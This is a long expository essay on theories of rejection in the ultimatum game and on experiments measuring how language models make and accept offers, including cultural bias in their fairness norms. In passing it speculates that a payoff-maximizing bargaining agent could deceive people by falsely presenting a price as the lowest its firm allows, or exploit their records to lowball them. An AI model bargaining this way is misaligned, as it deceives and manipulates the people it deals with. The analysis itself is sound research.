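Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested this in 2003 by limiting the proposer's choices. The proposer could always offer an 8/2 split in their own favour, but the alternative varied. Separately, Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of various splits of 10 francs from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (kindest), as described in *A theory of reciprocity* (2006). The table shows the students' ratings alongside the 2003 rejection rates, which Nicklisch and Wolff report in *On the Nature of Reciprocity* (2011).

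| What else the proposer could have offered | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Kindness rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| An equal split (in the rating study, any split) | 44.4% | −71.9 |
| Nothing else | 18% | −31.5 |
| Only something worse for the responder | 8.9% | −9.1 |

The result of accepting is the same in every row, so a theory based only on inequality predicts equal rejection rates. A theory based only on intentions predicts no rejections when the proposer had no choice. Both predictions are wrong, so Falk and Fischbacher combine the two theories. In their theory, the kindness of an offer is the responder's money minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For an 8/2 split that the proposer chose freely, the factor is 1 and kindness is −6. Taken at face value, the students' ratings imply a factor of about 0.44 when the proposer had no alternative, which makes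 kindness about −2.6. The responder weighs the satisfaction of hurting an unkind proposer against losing the $2.

People don't blame proposers for declining to put themselves at a disadvantage. When the only alternative was to keep 2 francs and give away 8, students rated the 8/2 split at −47.7, much less harshly than when an equal split was possible.

Nicklisch and Wolff designed a version of the game in which the two theories predict different punishments. In Bonn, 153 pairs of participants, mostly students, bargained over €12. A responder who rejected an offer still got a quarter or half of it, depending on the treatment, and could then set the proposer's payoff at no further cost. A responder who dislikes inequality should leave both players with the same amount. Most reciprocity theories predict that an unkind proposer gets nothing, since harsher punishment costs no more. Only about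 17 percent of responders fitted the inequality theories, and between 18 and 38 percent fitted the usual reciprocity theories. Many of the rest punished lower offers more severely. Reciprocity theories seem to identify an important motive but describe its strength badly.

#### Offers from computers

If intentions matter, people should reject fewer unfair offers from a computer than from a person. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003) tested this with 19 responders, who each received ten offers from people they had just met and ten from a computer. The researchers had scripted both sets with the same amounts, so only the responders' beliefs about who made the offers differed. Responders rejected offers of $1 and $2 out of $10 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them.

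This is weaker evidence for intentions than it looks. When a computer proposes to keep $8, no person gets the $8, so a responder who dislikes being behind other people has no reason to refuse. Sally Blount ran a cleaner test in 1995, in which a random device chose the split but a person still received the proposer's share. According to Falk and Fischbacher, responders still punished low offers, but only weakly.

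An AI agent that bargains for a firm doesn't quite match either experiment. The firm gets the money and chooses the agent's instructions, so the other side may well see a low offer as intentional. People might be lenient towards the software but still angry with the firm.

An agent that imitates reciprocal people should refuse unfair offers less often when it learns that the proposer had no fairer option, or that the offer came from a random device. An agent that maximizes its gain from a single deal could exploit the same tendency in people by appearing constrained, for example by presenting its price as the lowest the firm allows. A record of past deals would make this harder, because a customer who sees that a seller's agent has just given three others a better price knows that the agent had a choice.

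### Habits from repeated dealings

The economist Ken Binmore has argued that players bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. People mostly deal with the same shopkeepers, colleagues and relatives repeatedly, so turning down a bad offer today can bring a better one tomorrow. In an experiment, they follow the same habit with a stranger they will never meet again. If he is right, their refusals are mistakes, and practice should eventually correct them.

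Practice could take a very long time, however. If a responder refuses an offer of $1 out of $10, the proposer loses $9 and the responder only $1, so proposers have much more reason to learn quickly. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, modelled learning with constant small disturbances and argued that responders are likely to be "noisier" than proposers. Play can then settle at a Nash equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect, in which responders keep refusing low offers and proposers keep making higher ones.

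The process also weakens once most proposers have learned to make decent offers, because responders then rarely see a low one and get little practice in accepting it. If one offer in 50 is $2 and the rest are acceptable, a habit of refusing $2 costs the responder an average of 4 cents a game. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) note in their survey of the field, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, that simulated players of this kind often need thousands of rounds to come close to the selfish prediction.

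Fehr and Schmidt doubt that this explains human behaviour. They argue that the responder's choice is so simple that people are unlikely to keep getting it wrong. They also cite an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher in which people played ten games against different opponents under each of two conditions. Proposers knew nothing about the responder's past in one condition, and could see everything the responder had accepted and refused in the other. Slightly more than 80 percent of the 72 responders set a higher minimum acceptable offer when proposers could see their record, and they adjusted almost as soon as the condition changed.

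People therefore understand the difference between private and public encounters, which refutes the idea that they apply one fixed rule everywhere. Habit may still play a part when nobody is watching, because a person might recognise that a refusal is pointless and only partly suppress the urge to make it. Similarly, a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side knows the rule but still sometimes looks the wrong way.

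The habit theory predicts that an agent trained to imitate people will refuse low offers in one-off games, because it copies people whose lives gave them a reason to refuse. It might keep refusing indefinitely, since an agent that only copies text never loses money by refusing. An agent that learns from payoffs should lose the habit, but only as fast as it meets low offers. If its training partners nearly always offer half, it may be deployed without having learned how to respond to an offer of 10 percent. When deals are public, the habit suits the situation, and an agent that only maximizes its payoff would also have reason to refuse low offers if others can see its record.

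### Reputation

A tough reputation can also explain how refusal arose, even among creatures that never calculate its benefits. In 2000, Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund published an evolutionary model in which each player has an offer it makes as proposer and a minimum it accepts as responder. Players who earn more leave more copies. When proposers know nothing about their partners, the population evolves towards low offers and low minimums. Fair offers evolve if proposers can sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before, and offer less to those who have accepted less.

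A simplified version with invented amounts shows why this information matters. Proposers have $10 and can offer $4 or $2. A fraction x of them offer everybody $2. The others offer $4 unless they discover that the responder accepts $2, in which case they offer $2. They discover this about such a responder with probability w.

Here x is the share of proposers who offer $2 to everybody, and w is the chance that the other proposers discover a soft responder and offer $2 instead of $4. A tough responder, who refuses $2, earns 4(1 − x) on average. A soft responder, who accepts it, earns 2x + (1 − x)(4 − 2w). The tough responder therefore earns more when x < w/(1 + w). If proposers never learn anything about responders, w is zero and the tough responder never earns more. If they discover a soft responder half the time, the tough responder earns more as long as fewer than a third of proposers offer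 $2 to everybody. If they discover one a tenth of the time, that limit drops to about 9 percent.

So proposers must look at past deals and respond to them, not merely have access to them, and proposers who lowball everyone must be fairly rare. The record must also be tied to a lasting identity, because otherwise an agent that has accepted bad deals could start again under a new name.

Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment is good evidence that people grasp the value of a reputation. But people also reject unfair offers when they have no reputation to gain. Sanfey and colleagues told responders that other partners would not learn of their decisions, and many still turned down low offers. Reputation can explain this only indirectly, by having given people a disposition to reject unfair offers that persists when nobody can see them.

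The theory makes its clearest prediction for the maximizer with a record, which should refuse low offers without disliking them. The lowest offer it accepts should rise when more partners check the record and fall towards zero as its last deal approaches, because fewer later deals depend on the record. A maximizer that makes offers and can see other people's records would gain by offering each person the least they have accepted before. An imitator should ask for more when told its choices are public, if people in its training text did so.

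### Anger as a commitment

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explains how that disposition might work. He imagines a thief who is considering stealing a $200 briefcase. Taking the thief to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who knows that the owner is purely self-interested can steal it safely. But if the owner is known to become furious and sue regardless of the expense, the thief leaves the briefcase alone and the owner loses nothing.

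Anger serves the same purpose in the ultimatum game, because it makes the responder want to carry out what would otherwise be an empty threat to refuse. This helps only if proposers can recognise people who get angry and the signs are hard for others to fake. Otherwise everyone would pretend to have a temper, and proposers would stop believing it.

Good evidence links anger to refusals. Sanfey and colleagues scanned responders' brains and found that unfair offers from people increased activity in the anterior insula, a region that earlier studies had linked to anger and disgust. Responders with stronger activity there refused more unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.45 in the right insula and 0.39 in the left. But the study had only 19 participants. The same region is also active during pain, hunger and thirst, so we can't tell from the scans what the responders felt.

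In another experiment described in Fehr and Schmidt's survey, de Quervain and colleagues scanned the brains of people whose partners had just betrayed their trust. Punishing the partner activated the dorsal striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, even when the punisher had to pay to do it. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that people can have a taste for punishment much as they have a taste for chocolate. People punish less when it costs them more, which would explain why those who reject 20 percent of $10 accept 20 percent of a very large sum.

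Only anger or self-respect can explain some refusals. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does, yet Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that about 40 percent of people still turned down unfair offers. Refusing makes the outcome more unequal, and it can't punish or deter the proposer, who loses nothing. It looks like a reflex that usually serves a purpose but doesn't in this game.

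Responders refused real offers less often in Chen and Schonger's experiments, which is evidence against a flash of anger as the main cause of refusals. And in an anonymous laboratory, the proposer can't see the responder's temper, so anger can't deter a low offer beforehand.

A language model can reproduce the words of an angry customer, but by Frank's argument those words commit it to refusing only if it really tends to refuse and the other side can tell. An agent that imitates people might therefore write an indignant message and then accept the offer. It might also refuse in the impunity game because people do. An agent that maximizes its own payoff in a one-off deal should avoid insulting the people it makes offers to, since a rude message may provoke a refusal that the amount alone would not. If a maximizer has a record, its past refusals would prove that it tends to refuse, as a hot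 temper does in people. A rule that the agent cannot override could do the same if the other side could inspect it.

### Norms and expectations

None of the theories so far explains why people regard half, rather than a third or two thirds, as the fair share. Fehr and Schmidt assume that equality is the standard in the laboratory, where the players arrive as equals and draw their roles at random. In Bicchieri's theory, the standard is whatever norm people expect one another to follow.

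In a simple version of the model, let N be the responder's share under the norm, and k be how much the responder minds a violation. Accepting a smaller share s gives a utility of s − k(N − s), so the minimum acceptable share is kN/(1 + k). If k is 1 and the norm is half, the responder accepts no less than 25 percent. If the responder learns that people in this setting expect only 30 percent, the minimum falls to 15 percent, even though the responder minds violations just as much as before.

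When the norm is half and k is twice Fehr and Schmidt's a, this formula is identical to theirs. Ordinary ultimatum games therefore can't distinguish a dislike of inequality from attachment to a norm of equal division. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the norm. Proposers who earned their role offered less, and responders accepted lower offers from them, as Bicchieri's theory predicts if people think effort creates a claim. The refusals of large gifts in New Guinea also fit more naturally with a norm than with a fixed dislike of inequality.

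Henrich and colleagues propose that markets and other large institutions teach people fairness norms for dealing with strangers. Their data on markets support this explanation for the offers people make, but not for their refusals.

Third parties may help enforce a norm. In an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, which Fehr and Schmidt also report, an observer could pay to fine a dictator who had 100 tokens to share. About 60 percent of observers fined dictators who gave less than half. But a dictator who gave nothing lost only 42 tokens on average and kept 58, more than the 50 left after an equal split.

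Norm theories can easily become circular. If a researcher infers the norm from how people behave and then uses it to explain the same behaviour, no result could count against the theory. To avoid this, researchers have to measure expectations separately from behaviour, as Bicchieri and Chavez did.

If norms explain refusals, the lowest offer an imitator accepts should shift with the setting, the wording of the instructions and perhaps the language, because each suggests different expectations. A one-off maximizer would need to know the local norm to make a profitable offer, and an offer that succeeds in one market might fail in another. A maximizer with a record should follow the norm as closely as its partners and observers enforce it. It could refuse low offers and avoid making stingy ones, but it could also accept an unequal split that everyone in the trade considers normal.

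### Comparing the predictions

The theories make the same predictions in many ordinary cases, so we learn little about which one fits a model by watching it refuse 20 percent of the money. Changing one condition at a time is more informative. Removing the proposer's fairer option tests for intentions, making past deals public tests for reputation, and switching to the impunity game tests for anger. Even then, a model trained on text about these experiments could reproduce the human results without having the human motive.

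The table lists predictions deduced from the theories, not observations of AI agents. The one-off maximizer accepts any positive offer in every row, so its column shows only what it should offer people.

| Theory | What keeps rejection in place | Imitator | One-off maximizer, proposing to people | Maximizer with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of inequality | A preference for equal outcomes | Refuses low offers whatever the proposer's options were | Offers about a third, given Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population | Still gets half from proposers who dislike being ahead |
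| Intentions | A wish to punish unkindness | Refuses less if the proposer had no fairer option | Offers less if it can appear constrained | Provokes refusals if its record shows it offered others more |
| Habit | Refusals that cost little and seldom arise | Refuses in one-off games as if they would be repeated | Offers what responders are used to, and less if they unlearn refusal | Refuses low offers, because the habit suits repeated dealings |
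| Reputation | Proposers who check past deals | Asks for more when told its choices are public | Offers the least that each person is known to have accepted | Refuses low offers until its last deal |
| Anger | An emotion that others can recognise | Sounds indignant, and may refuse even when this punishes nobody | Avoids insults and offers more to people with a temper | Uses past refusals as proof that it will refuse again |
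| Norms | Shared expectations and the sanctions behind them | Changes its minimum with the setting and wording | Offers just enough to satisfy the local norm | Follows the norm as far as partners enforce it |

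## Do language models reject low offers, and what do they offer?

In 2022, Aher and colleagues used several GPT models to simulate groups of human responders in the ultimatum game. In 2023, Guo concluded from a set of games that ChatGPT mostly played as people do. In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared chatbots with a large sample of human players and found that the chatbots were towards the generous end of the human range. Models were less predictable as responders. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that models generally accepted lower offers than people do, but that Llama 2 13B rejected every offer.

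Later experiments cover more models and vary the stakes and the opponent. They mostly give the model no character to play, so they come closest to showing what an AI negotiator does when nobody has told it how to behave.

### Six models in sixteen situations

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played either for itself or as adviser to a person, and the other side was either a person or another AI. In a typical prompt, they told the model that it had $10 to distribute between itself and another AI model and that neither would get anything if the other declined, then asked how much it proposed and why. They ran each of the 16 versions at least 50 times, starting afresh each time, and kept between 779 and 1,600 usable offers per model. For the responder's role, they asked for the lowest share that the model would accept, or that the person it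 was advising should accept.

| Model | Mean offer | Mean minimum acceptable offer | Implied dislike of being behind (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

The last column converts the third into Fehr and Schmidt's measure of inequity aversion, a. If m is the minimum acceptable share, then a = m/(1 − 2m), so Gemma's 11.8 percent gives 0.118/0.764, or about 0.15. Taken at face value, these figures put GPT-5 mini's aversion to getting less than the other player near zero, and that of three other models below most people's. Mistral's is higher than that of the most envious tenth of Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, whose a is 4.

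These figures should be read with caution. Llama 3.2 demanded at least half in three of the four combinations of players. In the fourth, where it played for itself against another AI, its minimum was about 23 percent of $10 and fell towards zero as the sum grew. Its average of 36 percent matches neither pattern. The formula also distorts the results, because a grows without limit as m approaches half. A minimum of 45 percent gives an a of 4.5, a minimum of 48 percent gives 12, and no value of a can produce a minimum of half or more. If a model answers 10 percent once and 45 percent another time, the average answer gives an a of 0.6, but the separate answers give 0.1 and 4.5.

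Average offers are just as misleading. DeepSeek's model offered 33 percent on average, but most of its offers were far from that. It offered people about half, whether it was playing for itself or advising someone. It advised people to offer an AI 10 percent. When it played for itself against another AI, it offered a little over half of $10 but only about 6 percent of $10,000.

The small statistical errors around these averages can also mislead, because fifty answers from one model are unlike answers from fifty people. They show how consistently the model answers one prompt, but not how it would answer a slightly different one.

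### Who is playing, and for how much?

Four of the six models offered people more than they offered AIs. With the other conditions held constant, the difference was 27 percentage points for DeepSeek's model, 13 for Llama 3.2, and 7 each for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. Llama 3.3's offers to people and AIs did not clearly differ. Gemma offered people 24 points less than it offered AIs, which is surprising because people are known to refuse low offers.

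Offers also depended on whose money the model was dividing. Llama 3.3, which gave another AI nearly everything when it played for itself, cut its offers by 72 points when it was advising a person. DeepSeek's model cut its offers by 13 points, GPT-5 mini by 10 and Llama 3.2 by 5, while Gemma and Mistral hardly changed theirs. A model playing "for itself" has no use for the money, so nobody loses anything when it is generous. Commercial agents will act on someone's behalf, so the advice the models gave to people is probably a better guide to how those agents will behave.

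That advice was often bad. GPT-5 mini advised people to offer other people less than 4 percent on average, and Gemma advised about 3 percent. Students reject offers of 20 percent about half the time, so most of these offers would fail if the responders behaved like students. Both models seem to give the textbook solution, which Araujo and Uhlig call the rational benchmark, but it is rational only if the responder cares about nothing but money. To maximize its principal's payoff, a model would have to predict how people respond, and on Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions it would offer them about a third.

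Raising the stakes barely changes people's offers, but it changed most models' offers, and not in a consistent direction. For each tenfold increase in the sum, the offer fell by 13 points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3 and about 5 for both Mistral and DeepSeek's model. It rose by 6 points for Gemma and did not change for GPT-5 mini.

Human responders become more willing to accept a small share when the sum is large. Three of the six models did the same, lowering their minimums by 5 to 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum. GPT-5 mini and Mistral didn't respond to the stakes. Llama 3.3 raised its minimum when it played for itself against another AI, with a line fitted to its answers rising from about 2 percent of $10 to about 53 percent of $10,000. In the other three combinations of whom it played for and against, its minimum stayed below 8 percent whatever the sum.

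### Giving away more than half

People rarely make hyper-fair offers, which give the other player more than half, though there are a few exceptions such as the whalers of Lamalera. Mistral's and Llama 3.2's average offers were hyper-fair, and Llama 3.3 made hyper-fair offers whenever it played for itself against an AI. In one case, Mistral advised a person with $10 to keep $1 and offer the AI $9, to make acceptance likely "while not leaving myself completely destitute".

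When explaining such offers, the models often wrote that the other side's minimum was unknown, so a larger offer was safer. GPT-5 mini typically reasoned by backward induction instead, writing in one case that the responder should accept any positive amount, so offering 1 percent would bring the highest return. Some models misused game theory terms, calling the game zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat in a single-round game. Araujo and Uhlig also count it as an error when a model calls a generous split a Nash equilibrium, which is a little harsh, since any split can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

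In the abstract of their revised paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the "altruistic" offers reflect the risk of rejection. This fits what the models wrote, but it can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 offered another AI far more when it played for itself than when it advised a person, although the other AI was just as likely to refuse in both cases. If the risk of rejection explained the larger offers, Llama should have advised the person to offer a similar amount. Perhaps the model gave more weight to the user's money than to its own, or perhaps the phrase "I need your help with an economic problem" led it to produce a different kind of text.

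Small size may help explain the hyper-fair offers. Llama 3.2 has 3 billion parameters and Mistral 7 billion, and Araujo and Uhlig ran every model except GPT-5 mini on an ordinary notebook computer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small models, and the only clearly hyper-fair proposer was Qwen2.5-7B, which offered 60 percent. But Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and most small models don't make such offers, so small size is at best part of the cause.

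### What the offers cost

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money each model lost through its offers, by comparing what it would have kept as proposer with the most it could have kept. They assumed that a person accepts any offer of at least 25 percent, and that an AI accepts any offer that meets the minimum the model itself had named in that situation. For example, a model that offers a person an equal split of $10 keeps $5 of a possible $7.50, so it loses a third. If it offers 20 percent, the person rejects the offer and the model loses the full $7.50.

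| Model | For itself, against an AI | Advising a person, against an AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 28% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 56% |

The measure combines losses from offering too much and from offering too little, and only offering too much looks like excessive politeness. Araujo and Uhlig read these large losses as further possible evidence that alignment training has made models too accommodating. That is plausible for Llama 3.3 playing for itself, because it gave nearly everything away. But DeepSeek's model lost everything by telling people to offer an AI 10 percent, which is less than it said it would accept in the AI's place. GPT-5 mini's 96 percent loss can't come from generosity either, given how little it offered.

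The 25 percent cut-off also overstates how much a proposer loses by making fair offers to people. Real responders differ in the lowest offer they will accept, so each extra dollar offered makes acceptance somewhat more likely. In the hypothetical $10 game where the chance of acceptance rose from 0.20 at $1 to certainty at $5, an equal split lowered the proposer's expected payoff by only 12 percent.

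### Do proposers respond to the right of refusal?

Polachek and colleagues tested larger and better-known models, but only as proposers. They took the instructions from the high-stakes experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in India, which used four sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a fifth of 200,000. They ran each version of the ultimatum and dictator games 150 times per model. The table gives average offers in the ultimatum game for sums up to 20,000 rupees.

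| Proposer | Average offer | Offered more than as a dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| People in India | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

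The five models marked "No" gave more when the responder could not refuse, which makes no sense for a proposer worried about rejection.

The wording of the instructions may explain some of this. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so their instructions explain at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, and that the proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. This is why the average human offer is 19 percent instead of the usual 40. A model that believes this argument has no reason to offer more when the responder gains a right of refusal, because a sensible responder would never use it. The experiment thus partly tests whether a model sees through the argument, which is useful to know about a negotiator but isn't quite the same as whether the model understands the game.

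In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was a single rupee, but it often offered more, and in its written reasoning it worked out how low it could go without being refused. In one run it recalled "from studies" that people reject low offers, and estimated that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30 to 40 percent. Araujo and Uhlig judged that the models they tested were not repeating the experimental literature. DeepSeek-R1 clearly drew on that literature, but it used the findings to predict how the responder would react rather than to copy the usual offer.

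Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum rose, and its offers were tiny throughout. The shares offered by most of the other models rose and fell without a pattern. Nine of the ten models offered less when told they already owned 493 rupees, though some only slightly less. Among Andersen's human proposers, by contrast, wealth made no significant difference to offers.

Every prompt opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human, so the models had at least a minimal persona. In one version of the ultimatum game, the prompt repeated this instruction near the end, and seven of the ten models offered more, although the repetition added no information. Instructions that do add information can have much larger effects. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues), the proportion of fair offers fell from 91 to 17 percent as prompts made 17 open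 models more selfish. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that inducing sadness or disgust in a small Qwen model made it refuse more unfair splits.

Comparisons between experiments are therefore risky. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5 percent in an experiment by Araujo and Uhlig, while GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent in one by Polachek and colleagues. The models and prompts both differed, so we can't tell which accounts for the gap.

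### Do refusals follow the incentives?

Araujo and Uhlig ask a model for the lowest offer it would accept, so the model neither sees an offer nor gives up any money by refusing one. People accept offers more often when they face a real one than when they commit in advance, so even a sincere stated minimum can overstate how often someone will refuse. A model's stated minimum may be only a statement about fairness.

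Bin Tareaf tested more rigorously whether models respond to the payoffs or repeat a memorised human habit. He gave twelve open models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with 20 games for each offer. In the ordinary version, a responder that refused got nothing. In the altered version, it got 40 points, so a responder trying to maximise its points should refuse any offer below 40. A responder that had memorised the human habit would refuse offers of up to about a third in both versions, so the offers between 30 and 40 points distinguish the two.

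Before this, Bin Tareaf had let each model respond to its own offers, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. An average rejection rate from those games could not have shown what the models were doing. The fixed series showed that they were doing very different things:

- Only R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering, refused nearly everything up to 37 points and accepted everything from 40 up.
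- Two models raised their minimums part of the way, as when Qwen3-14B went from 25 to 33.
- Two models lowered theirs, although refusing had become more attractive. Qwen2.5-14B went from 33 to 10.
- Qwen3-32B had no clear minimum in the ordinary game. When refusals paid 40 points, it refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it gave up points by drawing the line where people usually do.
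- Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, taking 10 points when it could have had 40.
- Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused almost every offer in the ordinary game, including equal splits.

None of the theories of human behaviour explains the last result, because a person who dislikes inequality, wants to punish greed or is guarding a reputation has no reason to reject an even split. Qwen3-8B's behaviour is equally hard to call rational, although it would have looked like a perfect payoff maximizer if only the ordinary game had been tested. Qwen3-32B comes closest to imitating people, because its threshold for accepting offers is at the human level rather than the level the incentives favour.

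R1-Distill refused the offers that a player maximizing its payoff in a single game would refuse. Bin Tareaf treats the link between this behavior and reasoning as exploratory because it rests on one model. Other evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, made very low offers in the rupee experiment, but the larger distilled DeepSeek model in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment offered people half.

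Stated minimums and actual decisions agree in one case, Mistral. Its stated minimum averaged 47 percent, and a Mistral model of the same size had a threshold of about half when it faced Bin Tareaf's offers. The Gemma models were much less consistent. An early Gemma accepted almost any positive offer in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Gemma 2 refused almost everything, and Gemma 3 named a minimum of 12 percent. The prompts differed as well as the models, but no one could have predicted any of these three results from the other two.

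The study of the early Gemma model also shows how easily a measure of inequity aversion can go wrong, because some or all of the model's estimated envy could come from the size of the units in which offers were made. Sums ranged from 2 to 10 units, and offers had to be whole units. The model accepted every positive offer, and the researchers estimated its a at 0.454, below their human benchmark of 0.6 to 1.0. They read this as a weak dislike of being behind, but a responder with no such dislike would also accept every positive offer. If the smallest possible offer is one unit out of N, the formula gives a responder who accepts it an a of 1/(N − 2), which is 1 when the sum is 3 units and 0.125 when it is 10.

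The researchers also estimated the model's dislike of being ahead, the b in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, at 0.542, about twice the human figure. They concluded that the model feels something like guilt more strongly than envy, the reverse of the human pattern. In versions of the game that gave the players a gender, it offered between 46 and 48 percent. Because these are ultimatum offers, they may reflect caution about refusal as well as a dislike of being ahead. A dictator game with the same model would have helped separate the two.

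### Is alignment training responsible?

Gu repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, collecting 6,832 offers and 8,532 responder answers. All five chatbots made offers in the human range. They offered people 4 to 25 points more than they offered AIs, and the minimums they would accept were 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person. All five lowered their minimums as the stakes rose, much as people become less willing to refuse. They still gave up 25 to 63 percent of the payoff they could have had.

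Gu infers that alignment training has moved the models towards human norms, and suggests that repeated rounds of it make a model behave as if it were human. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the same kind of training pushes offers far above the human range. Both could be right, because companies train their models differently. But if alignment training can explain offers of 40 percent and 90 percent equally well, naming it as the cause doesn't help predict what the next model will do.

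Gu compared one set of chatbots with an earlier set of research models, and the two sets differ in size, training text, developer and date as well as in alignment training. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) argues that GPT-4o's bargaining behaviour must come from training on human ratings because it stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the prompts. That stability suggests that the prompts' wording wasn't responsible, but it can't show which stage of training was, since a habit learned from the text the model was first trained on could be just as stable. Giving one model the same bargaining prompts before and after alignment training would settle the question.

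Offers alone reveal little about what training has done to a model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one copy of GPT-4o to follow rational self-interest and another to follow moral principles. Both proposed equal splits. The self-interested copy also expected a lot from the other player, so an equal split may have been its best guess at what that player would accept.

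In the other experiment, reported in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to be either generous or selfish in the dictator game and identified patterns of internal activity that differed between the two instructions. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model answered a neutral prompt. Strengthening them made the model give more as a dictator, offer more in the ultimatum game and demand more as a responder, and weakening them did the reverse. The model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, included as a check, hardly changed.

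This is better evidence about causes than a model's stated reasons, because the researchers intervened and measured the effect on behaviour. It suggests that generosity and refusal in this model partly depend on the same internal mechanisms. Because those mechanisms also affect giving in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, the risk of rejection is probably not the only influence on the model's offers. The experiment covers only one small model and doesn't show when that model acquired these patterns.

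The newest models named in these studies, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and their developers have since released several successors. How those successors would bargain is hard to predict from tests of earlier versions. Under identical instructions, the average offer rose from 2 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

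## Whose fairness norms do language models reproduce?

A chatbot that offers 40 percent in the ultimatum game bargains like the average student in a laboratory, but not like the Machiguenga, who offered 26 percent. Its resemblance to the students has several possible explanations. It may have learned the norm of one kind of society from its training text, and will then apply that norm in every market. It may have learned many norms, in which case changing the language or telling it whom to imitate should change its behaviour. Or it may be reproducing published results of the game from its training text, and its fairness could then disappear when a negotiation doesn't resemble the experiment.

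### Who wrote the training text

Psychologists call people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies WEIRD. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why training text favours them. Almost half the world, about 3.6 billion people, had no internet access in 2023, and English dominates language technology. Alignment training may add to the imbalance, because societies differ in what they consider harmful or offensive. WEIRD people also dominate the experimental literature, so a model would probably end up near the same 40 percent whether it learned fairness from everyday writing or from economics papers.

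Atari and colleagues tested for this bias with the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as trust, religion, family and politics. They asked a GPT model each question 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the model tended to resemble the population less as that distance grew (r = −0.70). On some dimensions, though, the model was an outlier that resembled no country in the survey.

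Newer models have a similar bias. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. When the models answered as a "typical person", their answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe on a standard map of cultural values. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country. Predictions were fairly good for the United Kingdom but much worse for countries that appear less often in training text. Describing the values of individual survey respondents, instead of just naming the country, improved predictions for those countries.

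Models may therefore contain more information about other cultures than their default answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model represent 43 countries internally, and compared this with how similarly people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. The correlation was at least 0.28 in each model, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone. But all these studies measure opinions, and Abels and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to behaviour. Somebody who values equality may still accept $2 out of $10.

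### Does the split change with the language or the culture?

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models divide 100 units with one another in English, Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi, with 360 games in each language. First offers averaged 43.3 units in English, 43.2 in Gujarati, 45.1 in Hindi and 38.0 in Punjabi. The 7-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is about as large as the gap between student laboratories might be, and far smaller than the 26-point range across societies in Henrich's second project.

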